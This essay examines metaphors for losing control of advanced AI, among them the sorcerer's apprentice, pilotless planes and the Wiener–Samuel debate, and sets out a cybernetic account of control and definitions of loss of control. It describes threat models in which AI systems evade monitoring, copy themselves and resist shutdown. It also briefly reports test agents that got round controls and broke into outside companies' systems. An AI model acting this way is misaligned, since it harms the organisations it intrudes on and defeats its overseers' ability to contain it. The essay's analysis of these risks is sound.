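# Metaphors for losing control of advanced AI: planes, cars, trains, races and runaway processes

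## What it means to say that a technology is out of control

Some researchers, executives and politicians warn that people may lose control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Others think the warning is far-fetched. Both camps argue by comparing AI development to other things, such as a plane with no pilot, a car with no steering wheel, a train, a race or an explosion. Such comparisons are about as old as the worry itself. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computing, wrote about machines taking control in a piece published after his death, and cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on how to respond to a loss of control. The characters in *Erewhon* have destroyed their machines for fear of being ruled by them.

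Anyone who uses one of these metaphors implies something about how fast AI is moving, whether anyone can steer it and what would happen if somebody tried to stop it. Speakers usually don't argue for these claims. Checking them requires some idea of how metaphors work and a more exact idea of what control is.

### How a metaphor works

A metaphor describes one thing, which linguists call the target, in terms of a familiar one, the source. The mapping specifies which part of the source stands for which part of the target. Explicit analogies ("AI is like a car with no steering wheel") work the same way.

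In the phrase "the economy is overheating", the source is an engine and the target is an economy. Temperature stands for the pace of price rises, coolant for higher interest rates, and the mechanic for the central bank. The metaphor highlights that heat builds up, that something breaks past some point, and that a competent person can lower the temperature before then. It hides the people who lose their jobs when an economy cools, because nothing in an engine corresponds to them. It also brings in a gauge that shows the current temperature, which an economy lacks. A central bank works from statistics that are weeks old and that statisticians later revise.

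A metaphor can mislead by leaving out features of the thing it describes, or by giving that thing features that belong only to what it is compared to. Anyone can check for both by comparing the two things feature by feature, but it takes experiments to find out whether a misleading metaphor changes anyone's mind.

### Control as a loop

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things that the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s, treats control in general as a feedback loop. For example, a thermostat set to 20 degrees measures the room's temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again as the room warms or cools. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) build on this tradition in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. For them, being in control means being able to set goals one could plausibly reach, and then reaching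 them reliably. Goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, do not count.

On this view, a controller needs a goal, a way to observe, a way to act, and enough time to do so. Any one of these can be missing on its own, and the results look quite different depending on which it is.

Control can fail because of the controller, even when the machine works. If a truck driver has a heart attack at the wheel, the brakes and steering still work, but no one is left who wants the truck to go anywhere in particular. A deadlocked parliament is a milder case, since it still exists but cannot decide what it wants. A controller may also be unable to give up a goal, like a tourist who sticks to the planned route to the airport after the road has closed and loses the whole holiday.

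On Air France Flight 447, the trouble began with a failure of observation. Ice crystals temporarily blocked the airspeed sensors, the crew got unreliable readings, and they eventually lost all control of the aircraft. As an example of a failure of action, Chin and colleagues cite the racing driver Ayrton Senna, whose steering column, on the account they follow, broke during the 1994 San Marino Grand Prix. Action can also be possible but too weak. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may not keep a room at 20 degrees in a blizzard. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby generalized this in his law of requisite variety: a controller's range of responses has to match the range of disturbances it faces.

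Controlling a technology depends on acting in time, which is easy to overlook. A doctor can choose the right antibiotic and still fail to stop an infection because the drug arrives late. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) includes time in its definition of lost control. The paper studies AI companies that let AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) write and change the companies' own code. It defines loss of control as the point when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt what the agents change within the time needed to prevent serious harm. One gap it identifies is that the public documents do not establish that a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough, given how quickly an agent acts. The same reasoning applies to every metaphor of speed, because a technology is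 too fast only relative to the time people need to notice and correct a problem. Shortening that time therefore helps, just as slowing the technology does.

Somebody has to decide how to act on what has been observed, and that decision can go wrong even when everything else works. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, engineers had correctly identified the danger that a rubber seal would fail in the cold. NASA's managers, under pressure to keep to a schedule, launched anyway.

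People can also lose control of a technology when every loop in it works. For example, a delivery driver might steal the company's truck and everything in it. The driver has a goal, sees the road, steers well and arrives on time, but the company has lost control because part of its system is pursuing a different goal. Better brakes would not have prevented the theft, and better eyesight would have helped the driver carry it out. AI researchers call the similar problem in AI misalignment, which means that a system tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intended.

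### What counts as losing control of AI

Carlucci and colleagues note that some researchers use "loss of control" over AI to mean only a permanent loss of human oversight, while others apply the term to temporary departures from intended behaviour.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published by the British government, uses one of the more severe definitions of losing control. It covers scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many kinds of task) "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. This definition excludes a chatbot that gives a wrong or even threatening answer.

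Three conditions must hold together for people to lose control of an AI system. The system must have the capabilities to undermine control, such as evading monitoring, carrying out long plans and surviving attempts to shut it down. It must have a propensity to use them that way, either because someone directed it to or because it is misaligned. And people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. A model with access to cloud computing, unlike a customer-service chatbot, can try to copy itself to new machines.

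Most of the disagreement among experts is about these conditions. Those who find the scenarios implausible expect that AI will never acquire the capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Those who take the scenarios seriously expect neither, and some of them consider human extinction a plausible outcome. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low to enable loss of control. Newer models have since overtaken the ones it was based on, and in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

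*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its scheme for responding to incidents on the definition's distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". If regaining control is extremely costly, people can still plan for it, but if it is impossible, they can only try to prevent the loss. Metaphors that end in a crash usually imply that regaining control is impossible.

The other is whether AI systems or people cause the loss. The 2026 report's chapter on loss of control covers active loss, in which AI systems undermine control, and sets aside passive loss, in which people gradually lose control by relying too heavily on AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both. It also recognizes that people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems, in which case control could be lost without an AI outwitting anyone.

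Chin and colleagues object that most writers on the subject describe what an AI system might do but never say what people would be losing. They define control as setting and reaching goals, so humans can lose it without any AI gaining it. Their clearest example is the courts. AI has made fake evidence easy to generate, but it is still hard to check, so a court can receive more of it than it has the capacity to sort. Judges then lose some of their ability to do what courts are for, even though no AI is running the court or trying to. On this account, the payments company Klarna also had a loss of control, though a recoverable one, when managers let staff numbers fall because an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of customer-service chats. The managers then admitted that they had gone too far and started hiring again.

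The drawback of this definition is its breadth. Chin and colleagues accept that by their standard people lose control all the time, as when they miss trains or when governments lose elections. A term that covers both a missed train and human extinction does not by itself indicate danger, so they say one must always specify who has lost control, and of which goal. They write this as a function f(g, s), which takes a goal g and a system s for pursuing it and returns yes or no. The function can return yes for one of a person's goals and no for another, even when the second is a step towards the first. They also hold that the failures to worry about are those from which nobody can recover, which brings them fairly close to the narrower definition. The two definitions still differ, though, because in the court example every AI system may be doing exactly what its user asked.

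People have lost control of an AI system or its development when they can no longer direct, correct or stop it. This definition is enough for judging metaphors if we also ask how hard it would be to get control back.

### The system and the industry

The phrase "out of control" can describe an AI system or its development, and speakers often switch between the two in the middle of a sentence.

The first target of control is a running AI system. Its operator or the company that built it watches it through logs and monitoring software, and can withdraw its permissions or shut it down. They may have only minutes to act. The second target is the industry that builds such systems, especially frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time. Those trying to control it are mostly governments. They learn about it from company disclosures and outside testers' findings,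 and they act through laws, liability and treaties, which takes months or years.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) sorts the risks described in 86 academic works into 13 categories, and it lists "control" and "governance" separately. "Control" is the risk that AI systems act against human interests. "Governance" is the risk that regulation and oversight fail because the technology is complex and changes quickly. The taxonomy records what scholars discuss and doesn't judge how likely any of it is, but the split is sensible because either can happen without the other. Companies might build stronger systems faster than any legislature could follow, even if every AI system obeyed its operator, and a strictly regulated industry might still produce one that escaped human control.

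Control of a particular AI system and control of AI development affect each other. Competing companies are under pressure to cut safeguards, which makes losing control of a particular system more likely. And where AI agents can change a developer's code and perhaps its training process, losing control of the system starts to mean losing control of what gets built next. Still, evidence about one kind of control is poor evidence about the other. For example, we can't learn whether governments could agree to a pause by testing whether a model shuts down on command.

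Some critics object that people cannot lose control they never had. This objection is weak when applied to a running system, which somebody switched on and can usually switch off. It is stronger when applied to the industry. No one has ever directly steered a whole industry, so a metaphor that includes a driver, or a missing one, may be misleading. But control can be indirect. A shepherd with a dog controls a flock without controlling each sheep, and a delivery company gets its parcels delivered by setting rules and bonuses. Governments have managed something similar across a whole industry at least once, without any single person or body in charge. After scientists observed that chemicals known as CFCs were thinning the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban them, and the layer has been slowly recovering since the bans took effect.

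### Five questions to put to an image

Five questions draw out what a speaker has taken on by choosing a particular image.

1. Who is at the controls? The answer may be a person, a company, a government, the machine or nobody. In real organisations it can be surprisingly hard to find out. Carlucci and colleagues, working from published safety frameworks and regulation, found an authority to pause or restrict the use of AI agents inside a company, and no named person or body to exercise it. Someone inside may well hold that power. Outsiders cannot tell.
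2. What sets the speed? It may be a pedal under someone's foot, the pressure of rivals, or a process that feeds itself. Only in the first case does it make sense to ask one person to slow down.
3. Can the direction change? Steering means changing where development goes without necessarily changing how fast. Some sources allow it and some, like a train on its track, barely do.
4. Can it be stopped safely? Stopping may mean shutting down a running system or suspending development, and neither has to be harmless. A driver who brakes hard when the rear wheels start to slide in a corner makes the slide worse.
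5. Who is on board, and did they choose to be? Control is always somebody's, and so is its loss. On the *Titanic* the captain lost his ship and his life, while some passengers lost their luggage and reached America late.

A metaphor need not answer all five questions. In the metaphor of the overheating economy, a mechanic is at the controls, and the speed depends on how hard the engine is working. The mechanic can stop the engine but risks a stall. An engine's temperature only goes up or down, so the metaphor can't express what the economy should be producing. It also has no passengers, so a speaker who wanted to talk about unemployment would need a different metaphor.

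## The sorcerer's apprentice: a machine that obeys and cannot be stopped

"The Sorcerer's Apprentice" is the story of a boy who puts a magic broom to work and can't make it stop. Marx and Engels alluded to it in 1848, when they compared modern society to a sorcerer who has lost control of the powers he called up. In 1960 Norbert Wiener used it to argue that people could lose control of automatic machines even if the machines did exactly what they were told.

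### What happens in the poem

The best-known version is Johann Wolfgang von Goethe's 1797 ballad, *Der Zauberlehrling*. An old sorcerer leaves his apprentice alone. The boy is tired of fetching water, so he casts one of his master's spells on a broom, which grows legs and a head, takes a bucket and runs to the river. Soon every basin is full. The boy tells the broom to stop but can't remember the word for it. "Master's word I have forgotten", he cries in the English version on the website WilderUtopia.

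The apprentice splits the broom with an axe and for a moment thinks he is safe. Then both halves stand up and keep fetching water, flooding the hall and the steps. He shouts for his master, who comes home, orders the brooms into the corner and tells them that only their master may call them up as spirits.

The story maps easily onto automation. The spell is a program, and the broom is the machine that runs it. The water is the machine's output, which stops being useful once there is enough of it. The forgotten word is an existing shutdown procedure that the operator can't produce when he needs it. The axe is an intervention by someone who doesn't know how the machine works. Computer administrators sometimes have the same experience when they kill a program and its supervising software starts new copies. The sorcerer is someone who understands the machine well enough to stop it.

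The broom never breaks down. After the apprentice splits it with an axe, water arrives twice as fast, so he has about half as long to remember the word that ends the spell. The rate doubles only because he struck the broom. The water doesn't create more brooms, so the story doesn't show self-reinforcing growth.

### Wiener's argument about speed and purpose

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), Wiener argued against the view, which he thought most people held, that a machine can produce only what people put into it, so people can always step in and change what it does.

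His counterexample was a program that played checkers. It scored possible moves by features such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and it adjusted the weight of each feature by comparing games it had won with games it had lost. After 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat its programmer, who had supplied the list of features but not the weights.

Wiener granted that people can eventually understand any machine they build, but he worried that they might not do so until long after it had finished its task. Similarly, a driver may see a wall ahead and still hit it because he can't react and brake in time.

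An operator who can stop a machine also needs to know when to stop it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he can't sense their position. People with a working off switch may likewise realize too late that they should press it.

The apprentice illustrates this only roughly, since he knows when the broom should stop. Wiener therefore altered the story a little, writing that if the boy had had to search his master's library for the right charm, he might have drowned before he found it.

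Wiener's other example, a bottle factory, fits better. Its owner programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. The factory doesn't need to run at superhuman speed for this to happen. Anyone could count the bottles, but the news that nobody is buying them reaches the owner too slowly.

The owner also asked for the wrong thing, since he wanted profit but told the factory to make bottles. Wiener pointed out that magic in stories tends to grant wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son. Wiener concluded that if we can't efficiently interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

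Wiener asked for certainty about the purpose only where people can't interfere in time. Elsewhere, they can correct a badly chosen purpose, perhaps after the machine has made some surplus bottles. His gravest case was a machine that learns when to launch a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country.

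It is hard to be sure that the purpose given to a machine is the right one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same point with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then turned his food and his daughter to gold. The paper also draws on research about contracts between people, which are incomplete for a similar reason. A foolproof contract might have to list an exponentially large number of unacceptable acts.

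*Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) raises a different difficulty, arguing that people often turn to an AI assistant before they know what they want. If somebody asks for an essay while still working out what to think, the assistant produces a polished one, and its choices of structure and argument take the place of those the writer had yet to make. The title refers to the Disney film *Fantasia* (1940), in which Mickey Mouse plays the apprentice and falls asleep while the broom works.

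This is a position paper with qualitative tests, so it can't show how common the problem is. In realistic writing, education and advice-seeking scenarios, assistants trained to collaborate by one method often produced finished work too early, while those trained by another tended to ask generic questions that delayed any help. The harm the paper describes is mostly wasted effort and poorer work. But the paper does expose a gap in Wiener's rule, because people can't check the purpose in the machine against the purpose they really desire if they haven't formed one.

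### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher whose checkers program had learned to beat him, published a refutation of Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote (abridged in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what people put into it comes out. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

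Part of this does answer Wiener. He had compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who dominated their duller Roman masters, and had warned that the machine rule Samuel Butler foresaw was coming nearer. If a machine has no will, it is not much like a slave.

The argument about the broom still holds, because the broom doesn't want anything either. An English fairy tale, "The Master and His Pupil", tells nearly the same story with a servant who plainly has a will. A pupil reads aloud from his master's book and summons the demon Beelzebub, who threatens to strangle him unless he gets a task. The pupil tells him to water a flower, and Beelzebub keeps pouring until the room is filling with water. Like Goethe's apprentice, the pupil can't stop his servant and needs his master to come home.

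Samuel's own account of his program helps Wiener's case. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune*, reported that Samuel insisted the program beat him without using any technique that people could not know. It won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. This is harmless in checkers, but Wiener feared situations like this, where people can't check a machine's analysis before it acts because they would need years to repeat it.

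The same article reports a similar worry from David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who thought that military computers might react so fast that the officers nominally in charge would have no time to decide anything. Burck found such warnings one-sided. He wrote that experts were already studying the problem and that a company that left its judgement to a machine would easily lose to smarter competitors. Such companies do lose to competitors, but their owners, like the owner of the bottle factory, often discover the mistake only when they go bankrupt.

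Another defence of computers was that any fault lies with the people who use them. In a magazine article printed just before the Wiener interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, the computer scientist Robert Fano compared a computer to a knife. A knife can be a tool for eating or a weapon, he argued, and nobody would ban knives because some people kill with them. Samuel (1981) used this kind of argument against Wiener, writing in draft comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's that people who shared his view were "flaying the computer for man's failings". He called Wiener's later concern with automation almost paranoid.

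Yet in those comments Samuel also quoted, and endorsed, Wiener's earlier view that the danger in machines comes from "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not from a will of their own. The bottle factory is that kind of danger. But unlike a knife, which stops cutting when somebody puts it down, the broom carries on after the boy has changed his mind, so the fault being human is less reassuring than Samuel thought.

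Samuel had a better argument. According to Burck, he held that people must understand intelligence better than a machine does before they can instruct it to be intelligent, so their ability to control machines would grow along with what the machines could do. If he was right, every intelligent machine would have someone who could control it, as the sorcerer could control the broom, because only such a person could have built it.

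This described programs that people wrote rule by rule reasonably well. Samuel acknowledged an apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of people. Some researchers were already imitating neurons with devices such as the Perceptron, which strengthened its own connections when it gave a right answer. Samuel thought a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

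Nobody has built such a copy. But today's leading AI systems belong to the Perceptron's family, because developers train them by automatically adjusting a vast number of connections instead of writing the rules themselves. Developers can therefore build a capable system without first understanding how it works. In a sense everything in it still comes from people, who chose the data and the training method, but knowing that is no longer enough to predict what the system will do.

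Even a correct instruction may not be enough. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates failures to specify what we want from failures in which the specification is right but the system learns to pursue something else. Samuel's account leaves out the second kind, and so does Goethe's poem, in which the broom does what the boy told it to do. Someone who pictures AI as the broom will look for the mistake in the instruction and may miss one that arose in training.

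### If the sorcerer doesn't come home

The apprentice is in control at the start of the poem, but once he forgets the word that stops the broom, nobody is in control until the sorcerer returns. The spell sets the broom's speed, and the apprentice accidentally raises it. He never tries to change the broom's direction, for example by sending it to water the garden, so the metaphor is of little use for discussing steering.

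In the poem, anyone who knows the word can safely stop the broom, which then goes back to its corner. The metaphor is too optimistic about machines that other people have come to depend on, because a hospital that switches off its scheduling software still has patients waiting. The boy chose to cast the spell and he is the one in danger, although the sorcerer never agreed to have his house flooded. The poem has no neighbours, so nobody unconnected with magic bears the risk.

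The historian Yuval Noah Harari uses the poem as a guiding metaphor for AI in his book *Nexus*. Philosophy Now's review, *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, gives his lesson as "never summon powers you cannot control" and replies that humanity has often set powerful forces in motion without intending the results. Goethe's sorcerer is less strict, since he summons spirits himself and objects only when an apprentice does it. Applied to AI, the sorcerer's rule would let competent developers carry on, perhaps under licence, while Harari's would forbid any system that nobody can control.

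The sorcerer's rule helps only if somebody is competent, and the AI labs, the obvious candidates, have doubts. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. The company reported that by mid-August, AI agents in its research organization were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour. A researcher checking all of it would have about three days of the agents' work to review for each day of their own.

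Wiener wrote that people can avert disaster only if their understanding of machines keeps up with what the machines can do. OpenAI, in another passage quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, said that it could not assume progress in safety would keep pace. That puts developers somewhere between the apprentice and the sorcerer. Unlike the apprentice, they can usually stop a system in their own data centre by cutting the power, but they may not know in time that they need to.

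Without a sorcerer, whoever starts the broom has to arrange beforehand how it will stop. The boy could have tested the stopping word after one bucket. He could also have ordered only ten buckets and not needed the word, just as the factory owner could have capped his stock of unsold bottles. Limits like these work against harms that somebody has thought of, but people still need time to notice the others.

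All of this is about a single machine, and it is hard to apply to the development of AI as a whole. Wiener ended his article with the development of science, in which fifty years are like a day in one person's life. Here the process is slower than the individual, but he thought the mismatch in speed caused the same sort of trouble. A scientist sees only a small part of what the work will lead to, and may not live to see the rest. Wiener thought scientists should keep asking where their work was leading, and he called it naive to assume that the faster people put new powers to use, the better.

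## The plane with no pilot

Goethe's broom endangers only one household, so it is an awkward metaphor for something that affects a whole society. People who worry about where AI as a whole is going often compare it to a plane, perhaps because a plane puts all its passengers at risk together, though they describe the plane in different ways.

In the most familiar version, which has no particular author, the plane is in the air and nobody is flying it. In another common version, engineers are still building the plane while it flies. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, describes a plane that the whole world boards and that never lands. In 2023, Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology with Tristan Harris, asked television viewers to imagine a plane that half its engineers thought had a 10% chance of crashing.

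Each version of the plane metaphor also implies whether we have already boarded, though speakers often don't notice this when they choose one. In the version with no pilot, we are in the air and need someone to land the plane. In Russell's and Raskin's versions, we are still at the gate and can refuse to get on.

### Planes that flew on with nobody at the controls

On 4 July 1989 a Soviet pilot ejected from his MiG-23 fighter shortly after taking off in Poland, because the engine seemed to be failing. The engine then recovered, and the autopilot kept the plane flying. It travelled about 900 kilometres west, across East Germany, West Germany and the Netherlands, and two American fighters followed it for part of the way. It ran out of fuel over Belgium and crashed into a house near Kortrijk, killing a young man inside.

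Helios Airways Flight 522 left Cyprus for Athens on 14 August 2005 with 121 people on board. Someone had left the cabin pressure switch on manual, so the air thinned as the plane climbed. The pilots mistook the pressure alarm for a different one that makes the same sound, and they passed out from lack of oxygen. The autopilot followed the programmed route to Athens and then circled. Greek fighter pilots who flew alongside saw the co-pilot slumped in his seat and the captain's seat empty. Later they saw a flight attendant, who had some pilot training, sit down at the controls. By then the first engine was running out of fuel. The plane hit a hillside, and everyone on board died.

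Neither plane flew erratically. On a radar screen, Flight 522 would have looked like an airliner that had arrived in the right place and was waiting to land. The danger was that nobody could change the plan before the fuel ran out. In terms of the control loop, each autopilot had a goal and could observe and act, but it could not adopt a new goal when the old one stopped making sense.

Someone who pictures AI as a plane with no pilot may therefore watch only for erratic behaviour. A plane flying smoothly along a route that nobody can change is also out of control. For example, an AI agent that keeps buying stock for a product its company has just discontinued might look normal in the company's logs.

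The crash in Belgium also shows a gap in the metaphor. Passengers choose to board a plane, but the only person the MiG killed was on the ground. People who never use AI may likewise be at risk from it.

A pilot doesn't guarantee control either. FLYING Magazine's *Pilotless*, a column by the pilot Peter Garrison, recalls two crews who crashed their planes. On Air France Flight 447, whose airspeed sensors were blocked, the first officer stalled the plane, and nobody in the cockpit worked out what was happening as it fell. On Eastern Airlines Flight 401, all three crew members were puzzling over a landing gear problem while the plane gradually descended into the Florida Everglades.

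Garrison expects AI to fly airliners better than people do, because it can practise rare emergencies thousands of times in a simulator. His argument depends on planes obeying known laws, which lets computers predict their behaviour very well. No comparable simulator exists for a society that is adopting AI, so whoever steers the development of AI has to learn in the real world.

### The Cessna that crossed America

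In September 2026 a small cargo plane flew across the United States without anyone on board touching the controls. Joby Aviation, best known for its electric air taxi, had fitted a Cessna Caravan with software that taxied, took off, flew around thunderstorms and landed. The plane left Concord, California, on 7 September and reached the North Carolina coast a week later, after flying 5,148 kilometres in several stages.

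A safety pilot was on board, though not every report made this clear. In accounts of the finished crossing, Ryan (2026), in *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast*, reports that the safety pilot made no control inputs, and Case, in *‘First’ trans-USA autonomous flight*, adds that this pilot sat ready to intervene throughout. Joby Aviation's *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026), published during the trip, says only that a monitoring pilot flies along "for select operations". The subheading of Paul (2026), *Autonomous airplane completes first cross-country flight*, says that the plane managed "without a human pilot", but a photo caption in the same article mentions a safety pilot.

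A second pilot was in charge from the ground, at times as far as 3,738 kilometres away. This pilot supervised the flight, talked to air traffic control and could update the flight plan. On Flight 522, no one could do that once the crew had passed out. Nobody was flying the Cessna in the ordinary sense, but it was under control the whole way, so a plane with "no pilot" is not necessarily out of control.

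A person in the seat can also reassure people more than it should. CzechCrunch's *Autonomní letectví zažívá boom*, a survey of autonomous aviation, warns that a pilot who spends most of the time watching screens may not be ready to take over at once when something fails. A person who approves an AI agent's work all day without finding a mistake is in much the same position. A speaker who says there is a human in the loop can usefully add how quickly that human could notice a problem and take over.

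Joby's ground pilot is a fair model for the control of a single AI system. A pilot for the whole industry is harder to find. President Trump proposed one in a September 2026 post, quoted by Common Dreams, in which he wrote that the only control AI needs is a strong and smart president. But the managers of each AI company, not the president, decide what it designs and builds.

The AI industry looks more like a crowded sky than a single plane. Every plane has a pilot, but no pilot controls the others, so air traffic controllers keep them apart by assigning routes and altitudes. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superintelligent AI, notes that the US aviation authority handles over 44,000 flights a day. A critic could say the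 AI industry has plenty of pilots and too little traffic control. This picture is less frightening than an empty cockpit and suggests a more practical remedy, because governments already know how to set up a regulator.

### Why a plane can't just stop

A wing produces lift only while air flows over it. Engineers write the lift as L = ½ρv²SC, where ρ is the density of the air, v is the plane's speed, S is the wing's area, and C is a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the oncoming air.

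Since the speed is squared, a plane that slows to half its speed has only a quarter of the lift, if nothing else changes. The pilot can make up for some of this by raising the nose, which increases C. Past a critical angle, however, the air stops following the upper surface of the wing, C falls, and the plane stalls. To stay level, a plane needs as much lift as it has weight. If W is the weight and C_max the largest value that C can reach, the slowest possible speed in level flight is

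v_min = √(2W / (ρ S C_max)).

A Cessna Caravan with its flaps extended must fly at roughly 110 kilometres per hour or faster to stay in the air. So anyone who compares AI to a plane in flight implies that stopping abruptly would be deadly, even if they meant to argue for stopping.

A plane that loses power can still land safely, though. When its engines fail, it can glide, losing height to keep up its speed. In 2009 Chesley Sullenberger's airliner hit a flock of geese just after leaving New York and lost both engines. He landed it on the Hudson River, and all the passengers survived. He had only a few minutes, but he could still steer the plane to somewhere flat. To stop safely, a plane needs a place to land and someone who can get it there.

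It is not obvious what in AI would correspond to a plane's minimum speed. Training runs, the long computations that produce new models, don't have one, because a developer that suspends a run still has last year's model and customers can keep using it. Investment may be closer to a plane, since a company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres could go bankrupt if its revenue stopped growing. But its bankruptcy would be a loss for its owners and lenders rather than a disaster for everyone.

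In Whitworth's late 2025 interview with Russell, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Russell thought there was a 75% chance that the AI bubble would burst. He hoped that this might bring "a decade of respite" in which to redirect the technology towards safe systems. In the plane metaphor, the bubble bursting would be an engine failure that could leave most of the passengers better off.

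The metaphor works best for AI systems that people already depend on. Suppose a bank hands its fraud checks to an AI system and dismisses the staff who used to do them. The bank can't switch the system off immediately without blocking customers' payments or letting fraud through. It first needs a few months to hire and train people, just as a plane needs a runway to land safely.

Planes on the ground are much easier to stop, up to a point. Before each takeoff, pilots use the plane's weight, the length of the runway and the weather to calculate a speed called V1. Below V1 they can still brake in time, but above it they have to take off, even if an engine has failed, because too little runway is left. AI researchers also use "takeoff" to mean a period of extremely fast progress. Nobody has calculated a V1 for it, so people who say it is already too late to stop are guessing, as are people who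 say there is plenty of time.

The throttles that control a plane's speed can also steer it, because more power on one side turns the plane towards the other. In 1989, according to Garrison in FLYING Magazine, an engine on a DC-10 broke apart and destroyed all three hydraulic systems, which disabled the flight controls. Dennis Fitch, an airline pilot travelling as a passenger, knelt on the cockpit floor and steered with the throttles of the two remaining engines. The plane crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, and more than half the people on board survived.

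A government that can't tell developers what to build might steer in a similar way, by slowing some kinds of work more than others. It could, for example, limit the largest training runs while funding safety research. It should not expect much precision, given that other pilots failed every time they tried to repeat Fitch's landing in simulators.

### Building the plane in flight

Managers often say that they are building the plane while flying it, usually to excuse something unfinished. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, has a more drastic version, in which a start-up founder jumps off a cliff and assembles a plane on the way down. When critics apply the image to AI, they mean that the public is also on board, without having chosen the risk as Hoffman's founder did.

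The image fits how companies release AI models, which they keep correcting after users find faults. Most software makers work this way, and for most faults it is sensible, since a bug in a spreadsheet program kills nobody and costs little to fix. Aircraft makers, by contrast, have test pilots fly a new design without passengers, often for more than a year, before a regulator allows an airline to sell seats on it.

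Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia and a prominent critic of warnings about AI, wants something like the aircraft makers' order. As Dina (2026) reports in *'Don't ship the product'*, he told the podcaster Ezra Klein in September 2026 that AI labs shouldn't ship models they can't control, and he supported auditors. But he opposes slowing down. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world*, he said that "we should go as fast as we can" and never ship a product before it is ready.

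In aviation these two demands fit together well, because a half-built plane in a hangar can't hurt anyone outside. But AI models can do harm outside the lab while they are still being tested. NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* recounts that models OpenAI was still evaluating got around its controls, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Google has acknowledged that its Gemini agents got into the systems of three real companies during a security test. A rule about what to ship would not by itself have prevented either incident. To get the protection a hangar gives, a lab would also need test environments its models can't leave.

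### The plane that never lands

Russell uses the plane to describe a later stage, when AI systems are more powerful than people. He told Whitworth that we board an ordinary plane because we know a system is in place to make sure it works. But a plane that carries the whole world and never lands "has to work perfectly for ever, having never been tried or tested before". He would not board it unless he was absolutely sure that everyone had done their job.

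Landing lets mechanics inspect a plane and replace worn parts, and it lets an airline ground a whole fleet after one plane turns out to be faulty. A plane that never lands can't be inspected, repaired or grounded, and its risk keeps adding up. If the chance of disaster is p in every year, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, however small p is.

Russell's plane would be far too dangerous even if it were as safe as a modern airliner. *If Anyone Builds It* puts the American record over the past two decades at about one fatal accident per 20 million flight hours. A single plane flying nonstop would take about 2,300 years to fly that long, so at that rate the chance of human extinction would be about one in 2,300 every year. The comparison is rough, since most accidents happen during takeoff or landing, which Russell's plane would do once or never.

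Russell's own limit is far stricter. He argues that if we accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Together, these figures give a present risk of about one in 1,000 per year, or nearly 10% over a century. That is close to many other estimates and, like them, is a guess rather than a measurement.

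"Perfectly for ever" is a stricter condition than necessary, however, because the risk only has to fall fast enough. If each year's risk were half that of the year before, the total over all future years would stay below twice the risk of the first year. For the risk to fall like this, people would have to keep finding and repairing faults while the plane is in the air, which sounds reckless in the image of the half-built plane.

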